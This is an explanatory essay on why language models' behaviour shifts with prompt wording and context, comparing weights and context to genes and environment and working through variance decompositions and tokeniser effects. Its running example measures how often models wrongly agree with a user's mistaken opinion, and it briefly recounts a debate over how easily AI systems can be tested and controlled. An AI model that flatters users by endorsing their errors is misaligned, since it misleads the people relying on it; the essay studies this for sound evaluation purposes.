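# Prompt and context sensitivity in language models as an interaction between weights and environment

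## Weights, contexts and the comparison with genes and environments

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Its developer trains the program and then runs many copies, all containing the same numbers. The copies still behave differently when they receive different text, even where the difference looks too small to matter. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the layout of a prompt (spacing, separators, capital letters) could move the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on the same task by as much as 76 percentage points.

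A language model's answers can change when a prompt is reworded, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. They call it context sensitivity when more than the wording changes, such as when the model is given a new role or the question follows a long conversation. This complicates efforts to find out what a model is like, because a company tests a model for dishonesty or bias with one set of prompts and its customers then use others. Biologists have argued about a similar problem since the 1930s, because organisms with the same genes develop differently in different environments, and their vocabulary applies fairly well to models.

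### What a model computes

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. Large models have billions of them, and they stay the same in ordinary use, however many questions the model answers. The *context*, which does vary, is all the text the model receives before it produces its next piece of output. It includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, any documents or search results that other software has added, and everything the model has written so far.

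Models process text in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The weights define a fixed function that takes a context and assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". If a sentence before it says that every city in this story has swapped names with its neighbour, the probabilities change, even though the function stays the same.

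To get actual text, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the function again. The *sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The model first computes a score *z* for each token, and the token's probability is then proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the likelier token now comes up about 94% of the time. A temperature of 2 takes the square root, and the figure drops to 67%. At temperature zero the software simply takes the likeliest token every time, and the same context should always give the same text. (In practice it sometimes does not, because servers process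 requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the arithmetic rounds.)

An *instance* is one running conversation, made up of the weights and one particular context. Two instances that start from the same context can diverge by chance alone. If one samples "Yes" as its first word and the other samples "No", their contexts now differ, and each continues from its own answer.

Developers, and the businesses that build on their models, usually place instructions called the *system prompt* at the start of the context, before the user's first message. The user often never sees them. A system prompt might restrict the model to questions about insurance or assign it a *persona*, a character to enact, such as a patient maths tutor or a medieval knight. A chat model has a persona even when nobody assigns one. The first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of text, produces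 a model that can continue a document in almost any voice. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, so that by default it replies as one helpful character, the *Assistant*. This default is in the weights, while an instruction to reply as the knight is in the context.

### Genes, environments and interaction

An organism's *genotype* is its set of genes, and its *phenotype* is its measurable traits, from height to behaviour. In the comparison with language models, the weights correspond to the genotype, the context to the environment, and the model's behaviour to the phenotype.

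*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and range of environments, that is associated with genetic differences. It does not measure how fixed the trait is, though people often read it that way. In phenylketonuria, for example, a mutation disables a liver enzyme, so the amino acid phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. The cause is genetic, yet a newborn who immediately starts a diet that restricts phenylalanine avoids the severe effects. The mutation therefore accounts for much less intellectual disability in a country that screens every baby than in one that screens none, so heritability differs between the two countries even though the mutation is the same. Heritability also depends on which organisms are sampled. Among clones it is zero, even for a trait that genes strongly affect, because clones have no genetic differences.

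If the effects of genes and environments were purely additive, the average effect of a genotype plus the average effect of an environment would predict the phenotype. *Interaction* is the part of the outcome that no such sum can predict. Suppose that model A scores 80 on a test in one prompt format and 60 in another, while model B scores 60 in the first and 80 in the second. Both models and both formats average 70, so all of the variation is interaction. Someone who tested the models in only one format would conclude that one of them was better.

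The textbook demonstration comes from rats that the psychologist Robert Tryon bred for their ability to find their way through a maze. As Koehl (2015) recounts in *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity*, Tryon mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. After seven generations he had two distinct lines, the "maze bright" and the "maze dull". This is strong evidence that maze ability is inherited when rats grow up in the cages normally used for them.

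Cooper and Zubek (1958), in *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, raised bright and dull rats in either an enriched environment, with designs on the walls and ramps, mirrors, swings, balls, slides and tunnels, or a restricted one, an empty cage with grey walls. They compared these rats with bright and dull rats from ordinary laboratory cages. Enrichment brought the dull rats up to the level of the bright rats, which learned no better than bright rats from ordinary cages. Restriction brought the bright rats down to the level of the dull rats, which were already poor learners and got no worse. The two lines therefore differed by the usual large amount in ordinary cages, but hardly at all in the other two environments.

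How much breeding matters to maze learning depends on the cage, and whether swings and tunnels make a rat learn better depends on whether it comes from the dull or the bright line. If the effects of line and cage had simply added up, a better cage would have helped both lines by the same amount and the gap between them would have stayed the same.

The maze may explain part of this result. If it was so easy that good and very good rats scored alike, the enriched bright rats could not have shown any improvement, and a similar limit may have applied to the lowest scores. Tests of language models have the same weakness, since no model can score above 100%. The statistician Ronald Fisher had a similar concern about interaction in general, which he regarded as a nuisance that a change of measuring scale could often remove. The biologist Lancelot Hogben, arguing against him in the 1930s, thought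 that interaction was informative about causes and worth studying for its own sake.

Whether Fisher's remedy works depends on the shape of the data. Biologists plot a trait against a range of environments, with one line, called a *reaction norm*, for each genotype. If the lines are parallel, there is no interaction. Lines that fan out can sometimes be made parallel by changing the scale, for example to a logarithmic one, but lines that cross cannot, because rescaling doesn't change which genotype ranks highest in each environment.

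Examples of reaction norms that cross are easy to find. In one classic experiment, botanists collected seven genetically distinct yarrow plants, took three cuttings from each, and planted one cutting at low, one at medium and one at high elevation. Cuttings are clones, so the experiment resembles running copies of a model in three contexts. No genotype grew best at every elevation. The plant that was tallest at medium elevation was middling at the other two, and the best growers at low and high elevation did badly at medium elevation. Gupta and Lewontin (1981) also found that as the temperature rose, some fruit fly genotypes grew more bristles and others grew far fewer. Nobody could have worked out the reaction norm of a plant or fly genotype by measuring it in a single environment.

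Biologists also use "interaction" in a looser, causal sense, in which genes and environment always interact because no organism develops without both. Models likewise need both weights and a context to produce output, so saying that the two interact in this sense tells us little. The statistical sense is the useful one here because it allows for the possibility that weights and context don't interact. If every model responded to a change of prompt in the same way, there would be no interaction.

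The comparison has an important limit: a rat's cage shapes its brain as it grows, and the same rat cannot be raised twice, whereas a context does not change a model's weights. The weights are also already the product of long exposure to text, so in some ways they are more like an adult's brain than a genome. The parallel is between two statistical problems and does not require models to develop as animals do.

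### Twins, adoptees and exact copies

Researchers cannot breed people for a trait or assign children to environments, so they use naturally occurring cases to separate genetic from environmental effects. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, that is evidence of genetic influence. Identical twins who grew up in different families allow a more direct comparison. Adoption studies examine children who share genes with their biological parents but a home with their adoptive parents. These studies can also detect interactions between genes and environments. Research on adopted Swedish men found a higher risk of alcohol abuse among those who had both a genetic predisposition and a disadvantaged adoptive home.

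All these designs rest on assumptions that may be false. Adoption agencies do not place children at random, and parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. Even twins separated at birth have shared a womb, which can matter a good deal. Koehl describes an experiment in which Francis and colleagues transferred embryos of one inbred mouse strain into mothers of a second strain that behaves very differently. Mice that developed in the foreign womb and then grew up with a foreign mother behaved like the second strain on most tests of exploration, anxiety and spatial learning. Mice that had only the foreign womb, or only the foreign mother, behaved like their own strain. Researchers who varied only one of these influences at a time would have concluded that neither had any effect.

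Language models seem to remove most of these difficulties. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a version of this point in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that researchers can run large numbers of experiments on an AI, in a variety of simulated environments, to find out which interventions work best. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they add that the AI's "memories" can be reset each time, which makes the experiments "perfectly reproducible" and prevents the AI from adapting to what the researchers do. They contrast this with psychology and social science.

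Their point about resetting a system also applies to copying one. A psychologist who gives a volunteer two versions of a question has to worry that the first answer affected the second. If she gives the versions to two different people, even identical twins, she has to worry about everything else that differs between them. Neither problem arises with a model. She can start two instances from the same weights, give them contexts that differ by one word, and repeat the comparison ten thousand times. Apart from random sampling, only that word can explain a difference in the results. On this argument, exact copies are better research subjects than twins because they are more alike and the experimenter controls their whole environment.

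Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, objects that the argument depends on the kind of AI. He expects the most powerful future systems to keep learning while they work, as brains do. The weights of such a system would change whenever it did anything, so the results of earlier experiments on it might no longer hold. One reply is that researchers could include this learning in their experiments by saving a copy of the system, letting it learn in several environments and comparing the results. That is a reasonable reply, but researchers would have to test many possible learning histories instead of one starting point. Byrnes grants that the problem does not arise for language models with fixed weights.

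Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a rapidly growing body of behavioural experiments on AI agents and credits them with unprecedented advantages in scale, cost and experimental control. Researchers first used the agents as stand-ins for human participants. They now also study them for their own sake, because agents negotiate, make purchases and take consequential decisions on people's behalf. The ease of repeating these experiments also makes selective reporting easier, since a researcher can try fifty wordings in an afternoon and report only the one that worked. Preregistration, the remedy in Vaccaro's title, means committing to a design before seeing any results.

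Copying a model keeps its weights the same, but it doesn't make one context representative of another. Biology has a similar problem. Crabbe and colleagues, whose study Koehl also describes, tested the same strains of mice in several laboratories, using identical protocols and apparatus and standardising everything else they could think of. Genotype accounted for 30 to 80% of the total variability, depending on the behaviour, and several known differences between strains held up. But something in the surroundings still led to systematically different results between laboratories, and on some tests the size of the genetic difference depended on the laboratory.

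An experimenter who works with a language model can standardise its input down to the last space in the prompt. If she runs ten thousand copies under one system prompt, she will learn very precisely what those weights do under that prompt. But the people who later use the model will write their own system prompts, paste in documents she has never seen and talk to it for hours, so it is unclear how far her result applies to their use.

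## Separating the effects of weights, context and their interaction

Testing a model in one context is a good guide to its behaviour in others if most of the variation in behaviour comes from the weights, but may be misleading if the variation comes from particular pairings of weights and context. Researchers divide the variation among these sources using analysis of variance, a method also often used to estimate heritability.

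### A variance model and a worked example

Suppose a researcher runs several models in several contexts, many times each, and scores every answer. The analysis treats each score as a sum:

*score = grand mean + weights effect + context effect + interaction + noise*

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. A model's weights effect is its average score across all contexts minus the grand mean. A context's effect is the average score of all models in that context minus the grand mean. A model's predicted score in a given context is the sum of the grand mean and these two effects. The interaction is the model's actual average in that context minus the predicted score, and noise is the difference between a single run's score and that actual average.

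The *variance* of a set of numbers is their average squared distance from their mean. If every model is tested in the same mix of contexts, the variances of the weights effects, context effects, interactions and noise add up to the variance of the scores. Dividing each of these variances by the variance of the scores gives that component's *variance share*. The weights' share is the counterpart of heritability.

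Two hypothetical models, A and B, sometimes agree with a user who is wrong. Model A does this 10% of the time when the user asks a plain question and 50% of the time when the user has stated an opinion. Model B does it 30% of the time in both contexts. In this example, the two contexts are equally common, and the researcher has run each model enough times for noise to average out.

Both models average 30%, which is also the grand mean, so the weights effects are zero. Across the two models, plain questions average 20% and questions with an opinion average 40%, so the context effects are −10 and +10 points. For model A with a plain question, adding these effects to the grand mean gives 30 + 0 − 10 = 20%. The actual rate is 10%, so the interaction is −10 points. In the other three combinations it is either +10 or −10 points. The context effects and the interactions therefore each have a variance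 of 100, out of a total of 200, so weights account for 0% of the variance, context for 50% and interaction for 50%.

A company's choice of model still matters, even though the average effect of the weights is zero. Within either context, all of the variation comes from the weights. B wrongly agrees three times as often as A when the question is plain, but far less often than A once the user has stated an opinion. These gaps are equal in size and opposite in direction, so they cancel when averaged across the two contexts.

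Now suppose that 90% of questions are plain. Model A's average drops to 14%, B's stays at 30%, and the grand mean is 22%. The weights effects are −8 and +8, with a variance of 64. The context effects are −2 for plain questions and +18 for the others. Weighting their squares by how common each context is gives a variance of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 324 = 36. The interactions also have a variance of 36. Both models behave exactly as before, but the weights now account for 47% of the total variance (64 out of 136), and context and interaction account for 26% each.

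| Questions with a stated opinion | Model A's average | Model B's average | Weights | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 30% | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| 100% | 50% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The shares of variance are the same whether 10% or 90% of users state an opinion, even though model A is better in one case and worse in the other. Variance squares each deviation, so it doesn't show the direction of a difference.

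The share of variance due to noise also depends on whether the researcher analyses single answers or averages. A single answer either wrongly agrees or doesn't, so it is much harder to predict than a rate. If she scores single answers as 0 or 100 and the two contexts are equally common, noise has a variance of 1,900 and everything else has a variance of 200, so noise makes up 90% of the total. If she analyses averages of 100 answers, the noise variance falls to 19 and its share to 9%.

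### Lewontin's objection and a defence of heritability

The geneticist Richard Lewontin based a well-known criticism of heritability on this dependence on the mix of contexts. He published it in 1974, during a dispute over whether the high heritability of IQ meant that spending on schools could do little to change IQ. His article, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), describes the method as "a local analysis". Its result depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population contains, so it doesn't show how genes work in general.

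Lewontin points out that if two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to divide the wall between them, just as it makes no sense to divide a person's height between genes and environment. Analysis of variance instead divides up the differences between people, but Lewontin objects that this answers a different question. Genetic variance may be small because genes barely affect a trait, or because everyone has the same genes, as clones do.

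One of Lewontin's diagrams has much the same structure as the example of models A and B. Two reaction norms cross, and neither genotype is better on average over the whole range of temperatures. But if the population lives mostly at the cold end, the analysis finds a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction, the reverse of what is true over the full range.

Lewontin also rejects the common reading of genetic variance as the variation that would disappear if everyone had the same genes. For models A and B, with the two contexts equally common, the weights' share is 0%, so on this reading standardising on one model would leave the total variance at 200. But the variance doubles to 400 if every user switches to A, which swings between 10% and 50%, and falls to zero if every user switches to B.

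The exception is when effects are additive, because then it doesn't matter which environments are common. Lewontin thought additivity was rare and warned against inferring it from a small interaction in one population, because a narrow range of environments tends to hide interactions that appear over a wider one. The same warning applies to an evaluator who tries four similar prompts, finds that the models rank in the same order on each, and concludes that the order is a property of the models alone.

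The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied in *Heritability and Causality* (1993) that critics had greatly exaggerated these difficulties. *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (Oftedal, 2005) breaks his reply down into several claims. Sesardic holds that a local analysis is still causal, because a genetic difference that affects a trait in the environments where people actually live is a cause of the trait there, whatever would happen elsewhere. He adds that results should carry over to similar environments even without additivity, that additivity is more common than Lewontin supposed, and that heritability estimates are useful in several kinds of research.

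Oftedal accepts that heritability can trace local causes, and explains the disagreement with an example. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press triggers the movement, while the wiring and software are the background that gives the key this effect. Heritability analysis is used to find triggers, on the assumption that the background stays the same, whereas Lewontin was concerned that it changes. Oftedal is much less persuaded that results carry over to similar environments, because it is hard to tell whether two complex environments are similar, and differences that look small may matter a great deal. Oftedal finds no good evidence for or against additivity in human behaviour.

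In *Heritability and Etiology*, Egeland (2023) offers a more recent defence that does not depend on any particular theory of causation. Egeland argues that causes typically have three features: they are correlated with their effects, changing them changes their effects, and the effects would have been different without them. A heritability above zero indicates that genetic differences have these features, which makes it more probable that they cause some of the differences in the trait. Epidemiologists reasoned similarly from the association between smoking and cancer. However, Egeland assumes that there is no large interaction between genes and environments and no strong tendency for certain genes to occur in certain environments.

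Sesardic's point about local causes holds almost trivially for language models, because the experimenter controls everything that differs. Egeland's assumption is harder to accept, since the size of the interaction is what is in question. Applying results to similar contexts is especially risky for models, because contexts that a person would call identical can have very different effects, as Sclar and colleagues found with prompt layouts. A variance share is therefore a sound causal statement about the models and contexts in a study, but a weak basis for predictions about others unless there is independent reason to think that the reaction norms are nearly parallel.

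### The choice of scale and of contexts

Changing the measurement scale, Fisher's remedy for interaction, sometimes works for language models too. Suppose that adding a mistaken opinion to the prompt multiplies every model's odds of giving that wrong answer by nine. A model that starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) rises to 50% (odds of 1 to 1), while a model that starts at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) rises to about 8% (odds of 1 to 11). In percentage points, the effect is 40 for the first model and about 7 for the second, which is a large interaction. On a scale of log odds (the logarithm of the odds), both models move by the same amount, so the interaction disappears.

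One reason to prefer log odds for language models is that, when a choice comes down to two tokens and the temperature is 1, the log odds between them are the difference between the scores the model computes. This scale is the closest to the computation, and on it a context has the same effect on two models if it adds the same amount to that difference in both. Users, however, are affected by the percentages. A model whose rate of wrong agreement rises from 10% to 50% misleads many more people than one whose rate rises from 1% to 8%. No change of scale would remove the interaction for models A and B, because their lines cross.

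*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter in real data. In one analysis, three models answered 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four wordings of the prompt. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings, and all the terms involving the prompt together made up 2.7% of the variance. A reanalysis on the log-odds scale raised that share to 6.1%.

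Adding one prompt would have made a far bigger difference. Messing had written a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the models wrote longer replies and many were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded this wording under a general rule that prompts are interchangeable only if they have the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The rule is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, but users sometimes forget to specify a format, so a study of how models behave in everyday use would do better to include such prompts.

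A study has to choose which contexts to represent, and in practice most use a list that somebody wrote. *Diversity and its causes*, an article about Lewontin's work, lists several options for heritability: a uniform distribution of genotypes and environments, one that suits the researcher's interests, or one that reflects the history of the population and the environments it actually lives in. Biologists can at least use real populations. For language models, a uniform distribution over all possible texts would be almost entirely gibberish. A company's usage logs come closer to a real population, but their mix of contexts differs between products and changes whenever the company finds new customers. The mix also depends on the model, because people learn which prompts work and write more of them.

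### What copies and twins reveal about interaction

The correlation between identical twins who grew up apart estimates heritability if their homes are unrelated to their genes. The same design works with copies of a model. Given a large collection of models, half of which behave like A and half like B, a researcher could take two copies of each model, pick a context at random for each copy, and calculate the correlation between the two copies' scores across the collection. Since the copies reliably have only their weights in common, the correlation equals the weights' share of the variance in scores.

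When the contexts are equally common, that correlation is zero, because one copy's score does not help predict whether the other copy will score above or below average. But the correlation does not reflect the interaction at all, even though the two kinds of model differ in every context.

The researcher can estimate the interaction by comparing other pairs. Two copies of one model in the same context have the same weights effect, context effect and interaction, so their correlation is the sum of those three shares of the variance and falls below 1 only because of noise. Two randomly chosen models in the same context have only the context effect in common. In the example, with noise averaged out, the correlations are 0 for the same weights in separately chosen contexts, 0.5 for separately chosen weights in the same context, and 1 for the same weights in the same context. The interaction's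 share is therefore 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Most twin studies use pairs who grew up together, which means that any interaction between genes and the family home is counted as a genetic effect. In its simplest form, the method estimates the genetic effect by taking the correlation between identical twins, subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins, and doubling the result. The difference is doubled because fraternal twins share, on average, half as much of their genetic variation as identical twins do. The interaction follows the same pattern, since identical twins share all of it and fraternal twins share half.

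Suppose that additive genetic effects account for 20% of the variation in a trait, the home for 10% and their interaction for another 10%. The correlation is 0.40 for identical twins (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) and 0.25 for fraternal twins (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05). Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 30%, which wrongly includes the whole interaction as genetic. The essay *Gene-environment interactions* confirms this with simulated twins, where each added interaction raised the heritability estimate by its full amount. Interactions between genes and experiences that twins do not share, such as having different friends, count as environmental instead.

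Twin studies can count the same interaction between genes and environment as a genetic effect or an environmental one, depending on whether the twins grew up together. An evaluator who runs many copies of several models under one system prompt is like a researcher whose twins all grew up in one house. Copies of each model will behave very similarly, and the evaluator will tend to credit the weights for behaviour that depends on the prompt.

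The essay also distinguishes between interactions where an environment enlarges all genetic effects together and those where it changes them in unrelated ways. It cites an estimate that genetic variation accounts for about 21% of the variation in educational attainment among people of the lowest socioeconomic status and about 11% among those of the highest. Enlarging all the effects together leaves the ranking of genotypes unchanged, while unrelated changes can reverse it. Unrelated changes are therefore a much bigger problem for an evaluator choosing between models.

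### Published decompositions

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) applied the variance model to real output in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each combination. For each response, they counted the ideas and averaged their originality, which software had rated from 1 to 5. For originality, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt for 11%. For the number of ideas, the choice of model accounted for 51%, the prompt for 4% and variation between runs for 34%, which leaves 11% for the interaction.

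Much of the contrast comes from what the prompts requested. Several encouraged originality, for example by telling the model to avoid generic ideas or that it was the most creative person on the planet. None requested more ideas, and without such a request models differ widely in how many they produce. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 14 per response, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged over 150. Averaging probably also contributed, because an originality score is a mean over dozens of ideas, which reduces random variation, while a count is a single number.

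Only the prompts that explicitly encouraged originality raised it. Four of the ten prompts differed from the basic one only in wording, layout, order or spelling mistakes, and they scored about the same as it did on originality. The prompt's 36% share is therefore not a measure of sensitivity to trivial changes, and it would presumably have been much smaller if the researchers had used only those changes.

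The results show both kinds of interaction that the genetic research distinguishes. The "most creative person" prompt roughly tripled the variance between models, from 0.037 to 0.112, and also changed their order. Grok 4.1 ranked first on that prompt and as low as eleventh on others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second on every prompt. A single prompt would therefore have been enough to identify Gemini 3 Pro as a strong model on this task, but not to rank Grok 4.1.

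Other studies find that the prompt matters much less. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had sixteen models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on several aspects of teaching, using several prompting strategies. They compared each rating with a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. Their central estimates attributed 7% of the variation in squared error to the model, 2% to the prompt and 2% to the interaction between the two. The estimate for the prompt is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0 to 58%.

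The prompts did affect the ratings, but their effect depended on the model and the transcript. The three-way combination of model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14% of the variation in error, which means that a prompt could improve one model's rating of one lesson and worsen another's. Messing found something similar when AI judges rated the safety of chatbot answers. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. A small share for the prompt means only that no wording pushes all the models in the same direction. The wording still has its full effect on the ratings of an evaluator who uses a single model.

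The text a model reads is also part of its context. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) varied this text while keeping the instructions fixed. Seven models scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on thirteen measures. On average, 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed, 33% from some models generally giving higher scores than others, and 32% from models responding differently to particular transcripts. Because there was only one score per model and transcript, the 32% combines the interaction between model and transcript with any noise that remained at temperature zero.

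Individual measures differed widely from these averages. The transcript accounted for 74% of the variation in scores for positive or negative tone, but for only 4% when the models had to count names, dates, amounts and other specific terms and divide by the length of the text, even though that task had the most explicit rules. Boustanifar and Mansouri also related the scores to share-price returns, and for some measures the sign of the relationship depended on which model had done the scoring.

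| Study and outcome | Weights | Prompt | Weights × prompt | Largest other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 41% | 36% | 12% | repeated runs, 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 51% | 4% | 11% | repeated runs, 34% |
| Messing, safety ratings by AI judges | 44% | under 0.5% | 12% | differences between items in a category, 21% |
| Messing, MMLU accuracy | 7% | 3%, including interactions | counted under prompt | questions, 80% |
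| Hardy and Kim, error in rating lessons | 7% | 2% | 2% | four-way combination and noise, 24% |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri, scores for earnings calls | 33% | held fixed | held fixed | transcripts, 34% |

These rows describe different totals, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Messing's questions vary widely in difficulty, which adds a large source of variance that is absent from the study by Haase and colleagues, who used only one object, a plastic bottle. Messing also reports shares of the uncertainty in an average over many runs, where noise nearly disappears, while Haase and colleagues report shares of the variation between single responses. Brittlebench, a test suite described in the section on formatting and wording, divides up the variation within each model. Haase and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so their figure for the model also includes differences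 in sampling temperature and in any hidden system prompts. Some of what looks like an effect of weights may therefore be an effect of context.

### Crossed experiments on copies

A *crossed* experiment tests every model in every context. If each pairing is run several times, a researcher can measure each term of the variance model directly. The average for each model in each context gives the reaction norms, and the spread around that average gives the noise. Any variation among the averages that the separate effects of weights and context don't explain is interaction. Without repeated runs, the researcher could not distinguish interaction from noise.

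No study of human twins can trace how one genotype responds across many environments, because a pair of twins provides one genotype in at most two. Lewontin considered these patterns of response, called reaction norms, the real object of study, but thought it impossible to measure them for complex human traits. They are easier to measure in fruit flies, because breeders can reproduce a genotype at will. He plotted Dobzhansky and Spassky's data on the survival of fly larvae at three temperatures, with one line for each genotype. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, but most of the lines crossed, so the ranking of the genotypes changed with temperature.

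Weine, Smith and colleagues write in *Trade-offs in modeling context dependency in complex trait genetics* that such interaction between genes and environment is the rule in organisms whose environment researchers can control, but that in humans geneticists have found only a few cases in which including it explains the data better. Part of the problem is noise, because estimating a gene's effect separately in each environment means that each estimate uses data from fewer people. When they compared the sexes on 27 physiological traits, they found that for almost all of the traits, only 0 to 0.1% of genetic variants had effects in men that could be estimated more accurately from data on men alone than from data on both sexes. A researcher working with a language model can reduce this kind of noise by running more copies of it.

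Crossing, in which every model receives every request, also removes a confound found in observational studies of people, whose genes can influence which environments they encounter. Lewontin gives the example of genes that affect skin colour, which leads employers to discriminate and so lowers income. This effect would appear in an analysis of variance as heritability of economic success. Similarly, in ordinary use, if programmers choose one model and novelists another, the two models will produce different text even if they would respond identically to the same requests.

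A researcher who has the reaction norms can also calculate the shares for any mix of the contexts she tested. The five rows of shares for models A and B required only four measured rates. This largely answers Lewontin's objection for the tested contexts, though not for untested ones, since a company that expects 10% of its users to state an opinion can work out the result for that mix.

Running more copies is no substitute for testing more contexts. Suppose that a researcher wants to know a model's average score over some broad class of contexts, and samples *K* of them at random with *R* runs in each. The variance of her estimate is approximately

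*V*(context)/*K* + *V*(noise)/(*K* × *R*)

where *V*(context) is the variance of that model's average score from one context to another. More runs shrink only the second term. With a single context, *K* is 1, and even a million runs leave the first term as it was. Messing demonstrated a version of this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Messing used AI judges to score the same pairs of answers and calculated 95% confidence intervals in the usual way, from one judge and one prompt. By the time the sample reached 2,000 pairs, those intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The extra data had made the intervals narrower around the result for one particular setup.

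In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error (the typical error of the estimate) by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and three judges with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and improve the estimate by only another 5%. No experiment can cover every context, because twenty features that are each present or absent, such as a system prompt, a stated opinion or a spelling mistake, make over a million combinations.

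Crossed experiments are possible because a context, unlike a rat's cage, has no lasting effect, so a model can be tested in the contexts in any order. The same fact limits the comparison with genetics. These experiments measure how a trained model responds to its current context, whereas geneticists usually study traits that environments helped to form. Training is the nearest equivalent of an upbringing, and a researcher who wanted to study its effects would have to train copies from the same starting point on different data.

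## How a context changes what fixed weights compute

Analysis of variance can show that changing a space or label in a prompt affects a model's answers, but not how. The change has its effect through the calculations that turn the prompt into probabilities for the next token. Nearly all large language models perform these calculations with a design called the *transformer*.

### From text to tokens

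Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number from a fixed list. The model receives only these numbers. A space usually belongs to the same token as the letters after it, so a letter with a space in front is a different token from the letter alone. In Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The model has to learn in training that these two tokens stand for the same letter, because the numbers don't indicate it.

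*Mind the Gap* (2025) examines how this affects multiple-choice tests. The prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token. She can put a space after the colon and look up the probability of "D", or leave the space out and look up " D". The full text reads "Answer: D" either way, and published studies are split between the two methods. All fifteen models in the study scored 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher on MMLU when the space was part of the answer token. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points. The likely reason is that the token " D" normally follows a colon in ordinary text, while a separate space token followed by "D" is rare.

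The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but trailed it 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the answer, so their reaction norms cross. When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored exactly the same with both methods. Its tokeniser always separates a digit from the space before it, so both methods produce the same tokens.

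### From tokens to probabilities

The model looks up each token's ID in a table of weights and gets a *vector*, a list of often thousands of numbers. It also uses the token's position in the text. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and each layer has two main steps.

The first step, *attention*, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The weights turn each token's vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the model scores how well the token's query matches its own key and the key of every earlier token. The same exponential formula that turns scores into next-token probabilities converts these scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the token's vector. If the token is "she", for example, its query might match the key of a woman's name earlier in the text, so most of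 the mixture would come from that name.

Attention shares must add up to 1, so an extra token reduces the shares of the others. Suppose a token's query scores 2 with the word before it and 0 with itself, which gives shares of 88% and 12%. If a stray character adds a token that also scores 2, the word's share falls to 47%. The stray character also moves every later token by one position.

The second step, the *feed-forward network*, processes each token's vector separately, so the context can affect it only through what attention has already added. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute the scores that determine the next-token probabilities. (Some directions in these vectors correspond to personas, as the section on personas explains.)

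Almost any change to the prompt alters this final vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a transformer's weights start at random values and go through ordinary training, two different prompts give different final vectors with probability 1. They also found no two prompts that gave the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the next-token probabilities. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. It also doesn't establish how large the differences are, so a changed comma might affect only the tenth decimal place.

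Whether a small change affects the answer depends on how close the decision was. Suppose that only A and B are in play and the temperature is 1, so that the gap between their scores is the log odds of A. The probability of A follows from that gap:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = *z*(A) − *z*(B)

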